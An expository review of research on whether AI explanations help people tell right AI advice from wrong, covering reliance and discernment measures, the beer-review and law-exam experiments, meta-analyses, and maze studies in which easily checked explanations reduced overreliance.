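# Misleading AI explanations and human discernment in AI-assisted decisions

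## What an explanation is meant to do, and how discernment is measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer, called the AI advice, and a person decides whether to take it. Doctors use such systems to help with diagnoses, lenders to screen loan applications, and judges to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Many systems also show an explanation, meaning whatever they present as the reason for the advice. A feature-based explanation marks the words, image regions or data fields that most influenced the output. A narrative explanation gives the reasons in prose, now usually written by a language model.

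Studies have repeatedly found that people follow AI advice more often when it comes with an explanation, even when the advice is wrong. An explanation is misleading if it moves a person towards a wrong judgement, whether or not anyone intended it to. It is deceptive only if a person or a system produced it to argue that something true is false, or that something false is true.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European AI Act calls for human oversight of high-stakes applications. This requirement achieves its purpose only if the overseer can tell the system's good answers from its bad ones.

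### The experiment and the hope behind it

Nearly all the experiments follow the same design. A participant sees a case, such as a hotel review that may be fake, and then the AI's advice ("fake"). Some participants, chosen at random, also get an explanation. The participant then gives a final answer. Because the researchers know the right answer beforehand, they can score the advice and the participant's answer separately. The design comes from older psychological research on judges and advisors, with the AI as the advisor. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), studies of this kind surged around 2020.

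*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, and their designs were somewhat artificial. Twenty recruited lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI instead of building one. Simulation has the advantage of letting researchers decide exactly which advice is wrong.

The original argument for explanations was roughly that people can't check a recommendation given without reasons, but if they see the reasons, they can accept the advice when the reasons hold up and reject it when they don't. Researchers call the goal appropriate reliance, which means agreeing with the AI when it is correct and disagreeing when it is not. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes this goal as elusive, citing many experiments in which explanations failed to achieve it.

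An explanation can help a person tell right advice from wrong only if the reasons given for each differ and the person can notice the difference. If a system gives equally plausible reasons for whatever it recommends, its explanations don't help people judge the advice and may just lead them to follow it more.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that an explanation computed only from the case and the advice cannot change the decision of an ideal decision-maker, who has already extracted all the information in both. Such an explanation can only help people who have overlooked something, by drawing their attention to it. But drawing attention to the features that favour one answer is just as persuasive when that answer is wrong.

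### Three things that go by the name of explanation quality

When someone calls an explanation good, they may mean that it convinces people, that it is true, or that it describes what the system did.

Persuasiveness is how far an explanation moves people towards the advice, whether or not the advice is right. Much of the technical literature calls this plausibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the two words as synonyms for a property that does not depend on whether the model was right. Explanation correctness is whether what the explanation says about the case is true and supports the advice. Faithfulness is whether the explanation describes how the system actually reached its output.

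An invented example shows how they come apart. A phone app looks at a photograph of a mushroom and advises, rightly, that it is poisonous. Suppose the app reached this answer because the mushroom stands on dark leaf litter, as most poisonous specimens did in its training photographs. It could show any of these explanations:

- "The cap peels easily, and every experienced forager knows that edible mushrooms never peel." Many users would find this convincing. It is false, and the app never considered the cap.
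- "Free white gills; volva at the base of the stipe." This is true of the mushroom and is a good reason for the advice, but a user who doesn't know the words will shrug, and the app did not use the gills either.
- A heat map that lights up the leaf litter. This is faithful. It says nothing about the mushroom and will persuade hardly anyone.

The heat map might still be the most useful of them when the app is wrong, because a user who sees that the app looked at the leaves has reason to ignore it, provided they realise that leaves are poor evidence. A faithful explanation can help people catch an error, but it does not guarantee that they will.

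Correctness and faithfulness are the two properties people most easily confuse. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that an explanation can be plausible and objectively correct even though the model reached the same conclusion by different reasoning. The same problem arises with the step-by-step reasoning that language models print before an answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes this text as a valid path to the solution that need not be the computation the model performed, and which may leave out factors that affected the answer. Confusing the two properties could do real damage in court. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an interpretation attached, and believes that the interpretation reflects the model's reasoning. An interpretation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst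 kind to give that judge.

These properties also differ in how easy they are to measure. Researchers can measure persuasiveness directly by comparing how often people follow the advice with and without the explanation. Judging correctness requires someone who knows the subject. Faithfulness is the hardest to measure because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly, and participants' opinions provide no evidence about it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers use proxies instead, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different things.

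### From following advice to telling good from bad

The AI's accuracy, *p*, is the share of cases in which its advice is right. A person follows a share *r* of the right advice and a share *w* of the wrong advice.

| Measure | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *w* | How often the person follows the advice overall |
| Overreliance | *w* | How often the person follows wrong advice |
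| Underreliance | 1 − *r* | How often the person rejects right advice |
| Discernment | *r* − *w* | How much more often the person follows right advice than wrong |
| Accuracy (two options) | *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*) | How often the final answer is right |

The accuracy formula works because, with only two options, a person who rejects wrong advice is left with the right answer. With four options, they may reject the advice and still choose a wrong answer. In experiments where people judge claims instead of advice, discernment is likewise belief in true claims minus belief in false ones.

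How often a person follows an AI reveals very little about their discernment. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that is right in seven cases out of ten and a person who follows it in seven out of ten. If the person follows it in exactly the seven cases where it is right, the final accuracy is 100%. If they reject three good recommendations and accept all three bad ones, it is 40%. Someone who chooses at random which seven recommendations to follow averages 58%, but has an 18.3% chance of beating the AI's 70% in a single run of ten cases. Short experiments with few participants can therefore make people look more discerning than they are.

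Real participants sometimes do no better than the random follower. Schoeffer and colleagues re-analysed an experiment published by Liu and colleagues in 2021. The AI was right about 67% of the time, and people who saw static explanations followed it in 85.9% of cases. The breakdown implies that these people followed about 85% of the right advice and 87% of the wrong advice, a discernment of roughly minus two points.

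Some researchers prefer a measure from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with people trying to pick out faint signals from noise. Berger and colleagues treat right advice as the signal. Following it is a hit, and following wrong advice is a false alarm. The theory then splits behaviour into sensitivity, *d′*, and a threshold, *c*:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

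*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A higher *d′* means the person separates right from wrong advice better, and a negative *c* means the person leans towards accepting advice, whatever its quality. Two groups can be equally accurate but have quite different thresholds for accepting advice, which is the "hidden bias" in the title of *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026). Berger and colleagues applied the method to 16 experimental conditions with explanations, covering some 50,000 decisions, and found no clear overall pattern in *d′* or *c*, although explanations might have been expected to raise *d′*.

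Calibration is a separate matter, because it concerns confidence. A person is well calibrated if, of all the answers they give with 80% confidence, 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. To put a number on it, researchers can sort answers into groups by confidence and average the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share right|

Good calibration does not imply discernment. Someone who always follows an AI that is 75% accurate, and always reports 75% confidence, has perfect calibration and zero discernment.

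### Answering first, or seeing the advice at once

In the answer-first design, participants give an answer, see the advice, and then may change their answer. In the other design, they see the case and the advice together and answer once. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used the answer-first design and four showed the advice with the case (a few did both).

When people answer before seeing the AI's advice, researchers can observe how the advice influences them. If someone says "genuine", the AI says "fake" and the person switches, the advice very probably caused the switch. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four possible outcomes when the first answer and the advice differ. If the AI is right and the person was wrong, switching is good and keeping the first answer is bad. If the AI is wrong and the person was right, the reverse is true. If the first answer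 already matches the advice, researchers cannot infer reliance.

From these outcomes Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built a two-part measure that has since become common. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives it in the form of two fractions:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

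Measured discernment depends heavily on which cases are in the denominator. Berger and colleagues estimate, across ten datasets, that people who initially disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, a discernment of 14 points. If we add the cases where person and AI agreed from the start, and assume that nobody changes their mind after agreeing, people end up with the AI's answer roughly 82% of the time when it is right and 55% when it is wrong, a difference of 27 points. Part of that larger number reflects people's own competence, since they tend to agree with right answers anyway. Raees and Papangelis list another version, in which overreliance is the number of harmful switches divided by all initial disagreements. A reader comparing overreliance across papers should check which denominator each one uses.

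Having people answer before they see the AI's advice has drawbacks. They may cling to their first answer, and many real decisions don't begin with an unaided guess. Answering first can also change the behaviour being studied. Schoeffer and colleagues examined data from Tejeda and colleagues (2022), whose participants sorted everyday images. Participants relied on the advice less, and their final answers were less accurate, when they answered first than when they saw the advice at once.

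Showing the advice at once is closer to ordinary use, but a participant who agrees with the AI may have followed its advice or may have already thought the same. If researchers assign explanations at random, this coincidental agreement should be about equally common in both groups, so the difference between the groups still measures the explanation's average effect. Researchers can't tell from this design which individual decisions the explanation changed.

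Guo and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that researchers in this literature tend to judge reliance case by case with hindsight. They would count reliance only where the person and the AI disagree, and compare it with what an ideal decision-maker would do with the information available at the time. They divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. They applied this method to an experiment by Lai and Tan (2019) on fake hotel reviews. A heat map over the words and a plain statement of the AI's accuracy led to similar reliance loss, but discrimination loss was smaller with the plain statement. The method requires a record or an estimate of what each person would have answered unaided, which many studies lack, so the simpler *r* and *w* remain the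 common measures.

### When more agreement means more accuracy

In an invented example, an AI is right 75% of the time on a two-option task. Without an explanation, people follow 70% of its right advice and 40% of its wrong advice. An explanation raises these rates to 80% and 50%.

Of 1,000 pieces of advice, 750 are right and 250 are wrong. Without the explanation, people follow 525 of the right ones and reject 150 of the wrong ones, making 675 correct decisions. With it, they follow 600 and reject 125, making 725. Accuracy rises from 67.5% to 72.5%, but discernment stays at 30 points. (The signal-detection measure *d′* rises a little, from 0.78 to 0.84. The threshold changes more, from −0.14 to −0.42, which means people are more willing to accept any advice, right or wrong.) Even with the explanation, people are less accurate than if they had always followed the AI, which is right 75% of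 the time.

Give them a worse AI, right only 40% of the time, and let them react in the same way.

| AI accuracy | Explanation | Reliance | Discernment | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | No | 62.5% | 30 points | 67.5% |
| 75% | Yes | 72.5% | 30 points | 72.5% |
| 40% | No | 52% | 30 points | 64% |
| 40% | Yes | 62% | 30 points | 62% |

The explanation now reduces the number of correct decisions by 20, although its effect on people is the same as before. It adds 40 correct decisions in the 400 cases where the AI is right and removes 60 in the 600 where it is wrong.

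A real experiment produced results close to the upper half of this table. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on whether people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against reading the gain as better discernment, though the gain would have looked like a success for explanations if it had been reported alone.

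The point at which the harm overtakes the benefit is easy to derive. Call the gain *g*: the rise in how often people follow right advice, once they see the explanation. Call the loss *l*: the rise in how often they follow wrong advice. The gain applies to a share *p* of cases and the loss to the rest, so

change in accuracy = *p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*

This is above zero when *p* × *g* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *l*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives the break-even rule:

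*p* > *l* ÷ (*g* + *l*)

In the invented example, *g* and *l* are both 10 points, so the explanation helps with any AI that is right more than half the time. If it made people follow right advice 5 points more often and wrong advice 15 points more often, the AI would have to be right more than 75% of the time. An explanation that raises *r* without raising *w* helps at any accuracy above zero, which was the original hope for explanations. The inequality is reversed for explanations that make people warier of all advice, so these help only when the AI is wrong often enough.

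The rule gives every error the same weight, even though a missed cancer and a needless biopsy do different amounts of harm. It also assumes that *g* and *l* stay fixed as the AI's accuracy changes, which may not hold. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Dunning and colleagues (2024) in which people over-relied on highly skilled AI agents and under-relied on less skilled ones. If people adjust their general trust to the system they are using, an explanation may well add a different amount for a good AI than for a poor one, so values of *g* and *l* measured at one accuracy are only a rough guide to their values at another.

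## Product reviews and law-exam questions: explanations that raised agreement with right and wrong advice

By 2020, experiments on fake hotel reviews, loan defaults and quiz questions had reported that people decided more accurately when an AI gave reasons for its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed eight such experiments and found that in all of them the AI alone would have been more accurate than people with its help. In an experiment on fake reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. People can raise their scores by copying an AI that accurate more often, so gains like these are weak evidence of discernment.

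Bansal and colleagues proposed a harder test, complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together must be more accurate than either of them alone. On a two-option task, a person can beat the AI only by rejecting its advice on the right occasions. Each rejection of wrong advice gains a correct answer, and each rejection of right advice loses one. If *p* is again the AI's accuracy, and *r* and *w* the shares of right and wrong advice followed, the pair beats the AI when

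(1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*) > *p* × (1 − *r*)

To outperform an AI that is right 84% of the time, a person must reject wrong advice at more than 5.25 times the rate they reject right advice. Someone who rejects 4% of the right advice must therefore reject more than 21% of the wrong advice. Someone with no discernment can at best match the AI, by following its advice every time.

The researchers therefore wanted an AI about as accurate as the people it advised. When an AI is far more accurate than its users, they may well get wrong nearly everything it gets wrong, which leaves them few errors to catch and makes copying it a sensible strategy. Bansal and colleagues reasoned that if explanations did not help when people and the AI were similarly accurate, they were even less likely to produce complementary performance when one was much more accurate than the other.

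### Three tasks and an AI called Marvin

They chose tasks that need no special training and picked items so that the AI was about as accurate as unaided people were in a pilot.

| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Law-exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Positive or negative? | Positive or negative? | Which of four answers is right? |
| Items per person | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
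| People alone (pilot) | 87% | 85% | 67% |

The law questions tested logical reasoning and came from a preparation book for the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. The AI was a version of RoBERTa, a small language model by today's standards, and participants knew it as Marvin. They saw its advice together with each item and, after answering, learned whether they had been right.

One group worked without help. Another saw Marvin's advice with a confidence percentage, and the remaining groups also saw an explanation. This comparison was stricter than in many earlier experiments, because the explanation had to help people more than the confidence percentage alone, which most AI systems can supply anyway.

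Some groups saw reasons only for the recommended answer. For the reviews, these reasons were words highlighted using LIME, a method that removes words and scores each one by how much the model's output changes. Other groups saw reasons for the two most likely answers, with positive and negative words in different colours. An adaptive version switched between these two displays. Some participants saw an adaptive version in which one of the researchers had picked the most convincing phrase for each side, as an upper limit on how good the highlights could be.

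Highlighting can't show why an argument fails, so the law questions came with short narrative explanations. The researchers found no automatic method that could write reasonable ones, though people now routinely use language models for this. They condensed the book's explanation of each correct answer to at most two sentences. The book had no arguments for the other answers, so one of the researchers wrote them, in the same tone and just as concisely. When Marvin's advice was wrong, participants read an argument for an answer that its writer knew to be wrong, so the explanation was deceptive in the strict sense, although its purpose was research.

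The participants were American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The paper reports 1,626 participants, about 100 per condition. They earned five cents for each correct answer on the reviews, plus a bonus of 50 cents if they got more than 90% right or a dollar if they got more than 95%. Always copying Marvin gave a score of 84%, too low for a bonus. Each correct answer on the law questions earned 30 cents. Average pay was $15.77 an hour on the reviews and $23.34 on the law questions.

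### What the explanations changed

Every group that had Marvin's help achieved complementary performance, including the groups that saw no explanation. On the beer reviews, unaided people in the main experiment were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's advice and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlights for the recommended answer were right 88% of the time. This kind of explanation made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks (*p*-values from 0.22 to 0.64).

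The overall figure combines two opposite changes on the beer reviews and the law questions, where explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when Marvin was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The beer reviews had only two options, so the loss of accuracy there means that people accepted Marvin's wrong answers more often, which is overreliance. Overreliance may not explain the whole loss on the law questions, because with four options people could also choose a wrong answer that Marvin hadn't recommended.

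When an AI is rarely wrong, a small net change in score can hide a large rise in overreliance. Marvin was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong on eight. If an explanation leads a person to follow one more piece of right advice and one more piece of wrong advice, their total score doesn't change. But the share of right advice they follow rises by 2.4 percentage points and the share of wrong advice rises by 12.5, so their discernment falls by about ten points.

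None of the paper's four hypotheses was about this split between right and wrong advice, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of overall accuracy. However, the researchers had seen the same pattern in a pilot with a simpler AI and 50 workers per condition.

On the book reviews, however, highlights for the recommended answer raised accuracy by 5% when Marvin was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this was because most of its errors on books were ones that most people could spot unaided. Participants saw these errors, got feedback on them and may have learned to discount the advice, however convincing the highlights. Their descriptions of their strategies fit this explanation. In a coded sample, 30% of people on the book task said they mostly ignored the AI, against 23% on beer reviews and 11% on the law questions. The explanation was proposed after the fact, but it suggests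 that the effect of the same kind of highlighting can depend on how visible the AI's errors are.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed the review data and estimated that an ideal decision-maker who already had people's own answers could gain almost nothing from also seeing the explanations. Someone who has read a beer review has already read the words that the highlights mark. On another task, detecting deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation in the re-analysis reliably improved decisions. So the review experiment is a good test of whether explanations persuade people, but its explanations had little new information to offer.

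### Reasons for the other answer

In the pilot, showing reasons for both answers seemed to protect people somewhat when the AI was wrong, while showing reasons for only one answer worked better when it was right. People can't know in advance whether the AI is right, but its confidence gives some indication. The researchers therefore designed the adaptive version to explain only the recommended answer when confidence was high, and to add reasons for the second-best answer when it was low.

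In one example of the low-confidence display, Marvin wrongly rated a book review as positive, with 62.7% confidence. The screen highlighted the most positive and most negative sentences in different colours, so a reader who might have stopped at the praise also saw the complaint.

For each set of reviews, the researchers put the threshold at the AI's median confidence, about 89%. Marvin was right on 24 of the 25 reviews above the threshold and 18 of the 25 below it, so seven of its eight errors fell below the threshold.

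When Marvin's confidence was low, people agreed with it less often if they saw adaptive explanations than if they saw only reasons for its recommendation. This was the intended effect, but final accuracy was no better on any task than with the confidence figure alone. The hand-picked phrases did not significantly improve on LIME's highlights, although participants liked them more. On the beer reviews, 53% rated the hand-picked explanations useful, compared with 38% for the automatic ones.

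Part of the difficulty was that people had to work out the answer for themselves, not just doubt the AI. Even in the half of the reviews where the AI was unsure, its advice was right 72% of the time, so a person who became generally suspicious would reject more good advice than bad. The extra highlights may not have helped people work out the answer. In the half where the AI was confident, people had to find one error among 25 reviews, using a display that showed only the evidence for the AI's answer.

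The confidence figure alone was also hard for explanations to improve on. Suppose someone copied Marvin on the 25 confident beer reviews and judged the other 25 alone, with the 82% accuracy that unaided people averaged. They would get 24 + 20.5 = 44.5 of the 50 right, or 89%. The confidence-only group also scored 89%. The exact match is probably luck, since reviews that are difficult for the AI may be difficult for people too. Still, some participants did use roughly this strategy. Of the 90 in the coded sample who mentioned using the confidence figure, 24 described a cut-off below which they stopped trusting the advice.

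### The pooled evidence

Researchers soon had enough experiments for a meta-analysis, which combines results by taking a weighted mean. Each result is first converted into a common unit, usually the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. For *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues started with 393 articles and kept the nine that met their criteria. All nine reported accuracy on classification tasks and compared separate groups of participants who received different kinds of help.

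People with AI advice and explanations outperformed unaided people by 0.59 units, but that difference includes any effect of the advice alone. The more useful comparison, between advice with and without explanations, covered 11 treatments and 999 observations and found a difference of 0.07 units (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30). Individual scores on the beer reviews had a spread of about six percentage points, so 0.07 units would be less than half a percentage point of accuracy there.

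Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, so the average effect is of little use for predicting how any particular system will perform. The most negative result in their comparison came from *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), in which people answered two-option questions drawn from real-world data. The AI's predictions tended to help them, but the explanations for those predictions brought no specific improvement.

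Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence figure as a form of explanation, so they classified all of Bansal and colleagues' AI-assisted groups as "explained". That seems to have excluded the largest experiment on the question from the comparison between explained and unexplained advice.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They required each experiment to report accuracy or another score for people alone, the AI alone and the two together, so they could test for complementary performance, which they call synergy. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 units but fell 0.23 units short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

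Explanations made no significant difference. The shortfall was 0.25 units in experiments with explanations and 0.21 in those without. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might focus less on explanations and more on how the work is divided and how well people and the AI each perform alone. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 units. When the AI alone was better, the combination fell 0.54 units short of it. One set of experiments they cite used the same design and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. On bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

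This supports Bansal and colleagues' criticism of the earlier experiments, since people have little to contribute when the AI is much stronger than they are. It is less conclusive about the effect of explanations, because Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments that had explanations with others that did not, and these also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. They suspected that explanations might work differently with different types of AI, but had too few experiments to find out.

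Both meta-analyses also averaged over right and wrong advice. An overall effect near zero could mean that participants ignored the explanations. It could also mean that explanations made people follow both right and wrong advice more often, and the extra correct answers roughly cancelled the extra errors. Bansal and colleagues' separate results for right and wrong advice suggest that the second account holds on at least some tasks.

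Newer syntheses find slightly more benefit from explanations. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles, three times as many as Schemmer and colleagues, and compared explained with unexplained advice across 7,706 participants. Adding explanations improved task performance slightly. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true gain may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it marked important features, showed similar examples or described what would have changed the output.

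In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to do most of a meta-analysis. The agents found and read the papers and extracted the numbers. The meta-analysis includes 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. It covers only generative AI, so it has almost no overlap with the 2024 analysis. People gained more from AI help, compared with working alone, in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002).

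That is the most favourable pooled result for explanations so far, and it may reflect a real difference between a fluent written explanation and a few highlighted words. But the comparison is again between different experiments. The researchers call it exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested. People also gained more when the AI was better at the task than they were, so if the experiments with explanations happened to use stronger AIs, the gain attributed to explanations would partly reflect better advice. The analysis doesn't separate right advice from wrong, so we can't tell whether the gain came from better discernment or from more agreement with systems that are usually right.

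### Did the crowdworkers read the explanations?

One objection to the review experiment is that people clicking through beer reviews for a few dollars don't read the explanations, so we can't learn anything from their results about people who do.

If nobody had looked at the explanations, though, the groups with and without them should have behaved alike, apart from chance. On two of the tasks they moved apart, in opposite directions for right and wrong advice. Bansal and colleagues had also taken precautions. They admitted only workers with a strong record, set screening questions, discarded people who answered implausibly fast and paid for accuracy. (By their account only 35% of workers got through the law-exam task's screening, though the paper's pass rates don't square with its totals.)

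The participants' own descriptions suggest that many people looked at the explanations without testing them, perhaps because checking took as much effort as answering the question. In the coded sample, 138 people, or 42% of those who had seen explanations, said that they used them. Of these, 29 mentioned using the highlights to skim the review faster, and only 17 described using an explanation to check the AI's reasoning. The experiment had no group that saw meaningless highlights, so we can't tell whether people responded to the content of the explanations or were merely reassured that an explanation existed.

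The incentives were also weaker than they look. On the reviews, someone who copied Marvin throughout would have earned only 70 cents less than someone who got 46 of the 50 right. On the law questions, copying Marvin would have given 13 correct answers out of 20, enough for a $2 bonus and about $6.65 in total, while the average participant earned $6.30. So relying heavily on the AI was a reasonable way to make money there, regardless of the explanations.

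Pooled comparisons of participants don't show whether a person with more at stake would read an explanation more critically, because they concern AI help in general. Their findings are also mixed. In the 2024 analysis, neither crowdworkers nor experts differed significantly from other participants in how well they did with AI, but in *AutoAnalysis*, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other people did. Bansal and colleagues warned that their own results might not carry over to experts making high-stakes decisions, such as doctors diagnosing patients.

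## Mazes: explanations that helped people catch the AI's mistakes

Checking Marvin's highlights on a beer review took about as much effort as reading the review. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that this was why explanations had so rarely reduced overreliance. They chose mazes because checking the reasons for an answer can be much easier than finding the answer. In five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check.

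### A line through a wall

Each maze had four possible exits, and participants had to pick the one connected to the start by a path. The mazes measured 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that unaided people scored in pilot studies. When the AI is wrong, someone guessing at random among four exits picks the AI's exit only a quarter of the time, so overreliance is easier to detect than on a two-option task.

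Some participants also saw the AI's route as a coloured line drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the line ran through a wall, so anyone who followed it could catch the mistake. Others got the same route in words beside the maze ("left, up, right, up"). They had to find each step on the maze and keep their place until they reached the exit or a wall. The two explanations contained the same information, but the written one took far more work to check.

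Participants practised first alone and then with the AI, and found out after each practice maze whether they had been right. Those who saw the coloured line could therefore learn that a line crossing a wall meant a wrong exit. Participants got no feedback during the main task.

### Effort and reward

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain overreliance as a choice, though not necessarily a conscious one. A person can copy the AI's answer, which takes almost no effort but is sometimes wrong. They can solve the maze themselves. Or they can check the AI's explanation and solve the maze only if the explanation fails the check. They choose whichever option seems to offer the most benefit for the effort.

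An invented example puts numbers on this. A right answer is worth 100 points to someone, and effort costs points. Solving costs 5 points on an easy maze and 40 on a hard one. Checking a coloured line costs 4, and checking written directions on a hard maze costs 35. The AI is right 80% of the time, and both solving and checking always work. Then:

value of copying = 0.8 × reward

value of solving = reward − effort of solving

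value of checking = reward − effort of checking − 0.2 × effort of solving

| Situation | Copy | Solve | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, coloured line | 80 | 95 | 95 |
| Hard maze, no explanation | 80 | 60 | – |
| Hard maze, coloured line | 80 | 60 | 88 |
| Hard maze, written directions | 80 | 60 | 57 |
| Hard maze, coloured line, reward of only 40 | 32 | 0 | 28 |

The person would have solved the easy maze without the line, so the line prevents no errors there. On the hard maze, they copy the AI unless they have the line, and if the reward is small, they copy it even with the line. A person who checks the AI's answer and finds it wrong must still solve the maze, so the same arithmetic implies that if solving used up more than 80 points, copying would again be the best choice despite the line. The mazes may not have reached that limit.

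### What changed in the experiments

The results mostly followed this pattern. In the table, a positive number means people followed the AI's wrong suggestions more often under the first condition than under the second.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Easy maze: no explanation or coloured line | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium maze: no explanation or coloured line | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
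| Hard maze: no explanation or coloured line | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Medium maze: written directions or coloured line | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Hard maze: written directions or coloured line | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Hard maze: bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

These are coefficients from a statistical model, apparently on a log-odds scale. One interval elsewhere in the paper runs past 150, which is too large for a difference in percentages. If so, the odds of following a wrong suggestion on a hard maze were 5.7 times as high without the line as with it. Someone with a 50% chance of following a wrong suggestion without the line would have about a 15% chance with it.

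The researchers had also predicted a benefit on medium mazes, but the interval for those mazes includes zero. Written directions made no measurable difference at any maze size compared with no explanation. At least on this task, that result counts against the idea that people trust an AI more just because it offers an explanation.

The bonus study had 114 participants, who each worked for both bonuses. It also repeated the comparison between the coloured line and no explanation on hard mazes, and the difference was larger than before (2.47, interval 1.72 to 3.36).

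In another study, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits with an explanation as well. On medium mazes, they gave up about 17 more credits for the line than they did on easy mazes, and about 19 more than they did for written directions. Nineteen credits were worth just under two cents, but people gave up more in the conditions where overreliance fell.

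The line seems to have reduced overreliance by improving discernment rather than by making people suspicious of everything. In an exploratory analysis, it also raised accuracy on the hard mazes. Because the AI was right 80% of the time, general wariness would have lowered accuracy.

The researchers gave 15 people a line that turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them followed a wrong suggestion. This is the most striking result but also the least secure, because the group was small and the researchers compared it with people from the earlier studies. The colour change also comes close to labelling the error, and a system that can detect that its path crosses a wall could withhold the suggestion instead.

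Whenever the AI was wrong in these studies, the route in its explanation contained a visible error, but few real systems give explanations that always reveal their mistakes. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos acknowledged that developers had few explanation methods that took much less work to check than doing the task.

Vasconcelos and colleagues had also tested the idea on another task, registering two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text with the AI's answer highlighted in the passage. Highlighting did not seem to have a large effect, and the researchers stopped early. They later reasoned that even their hard version, five paragraphs long, was too easy to skim. That is plausible, since many participants described skimming or searching the text. But if researchers decide how hard a task was only after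 seeing the result, the cost-benefit account can fit almost any result. A stricter test would measure beforehand how much effort solving and checking take.

### Can the person verify the answer?

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who had both worked on the beer-review experiment, argue more broadly in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation can produce complementary performance only to the extent that it lets the person verify the advice. They compare mazes to NP-complete problems in computer science, which probably take a very long time to solve but have solutions that are quick to check. For example, colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match can require an enormous search, but checking a colouring only requires looking at each link.

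On this view, faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. A justification unrelated to how the AI found its answer is still useful if it lets the person confirm the answer.

An explanation that allowed perfect verification would make even a poor AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 80% of the time working with an AI that sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, they accept those answers and classify the other images themselves. Their expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, slightly better than working alone.

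As evidence, Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed verification. All five where it did, including the mazes, showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 showed it, and in those three, people had done as well with the AI's advice and confidence alone. Every result fits their claim, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, so the fit is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would have been.

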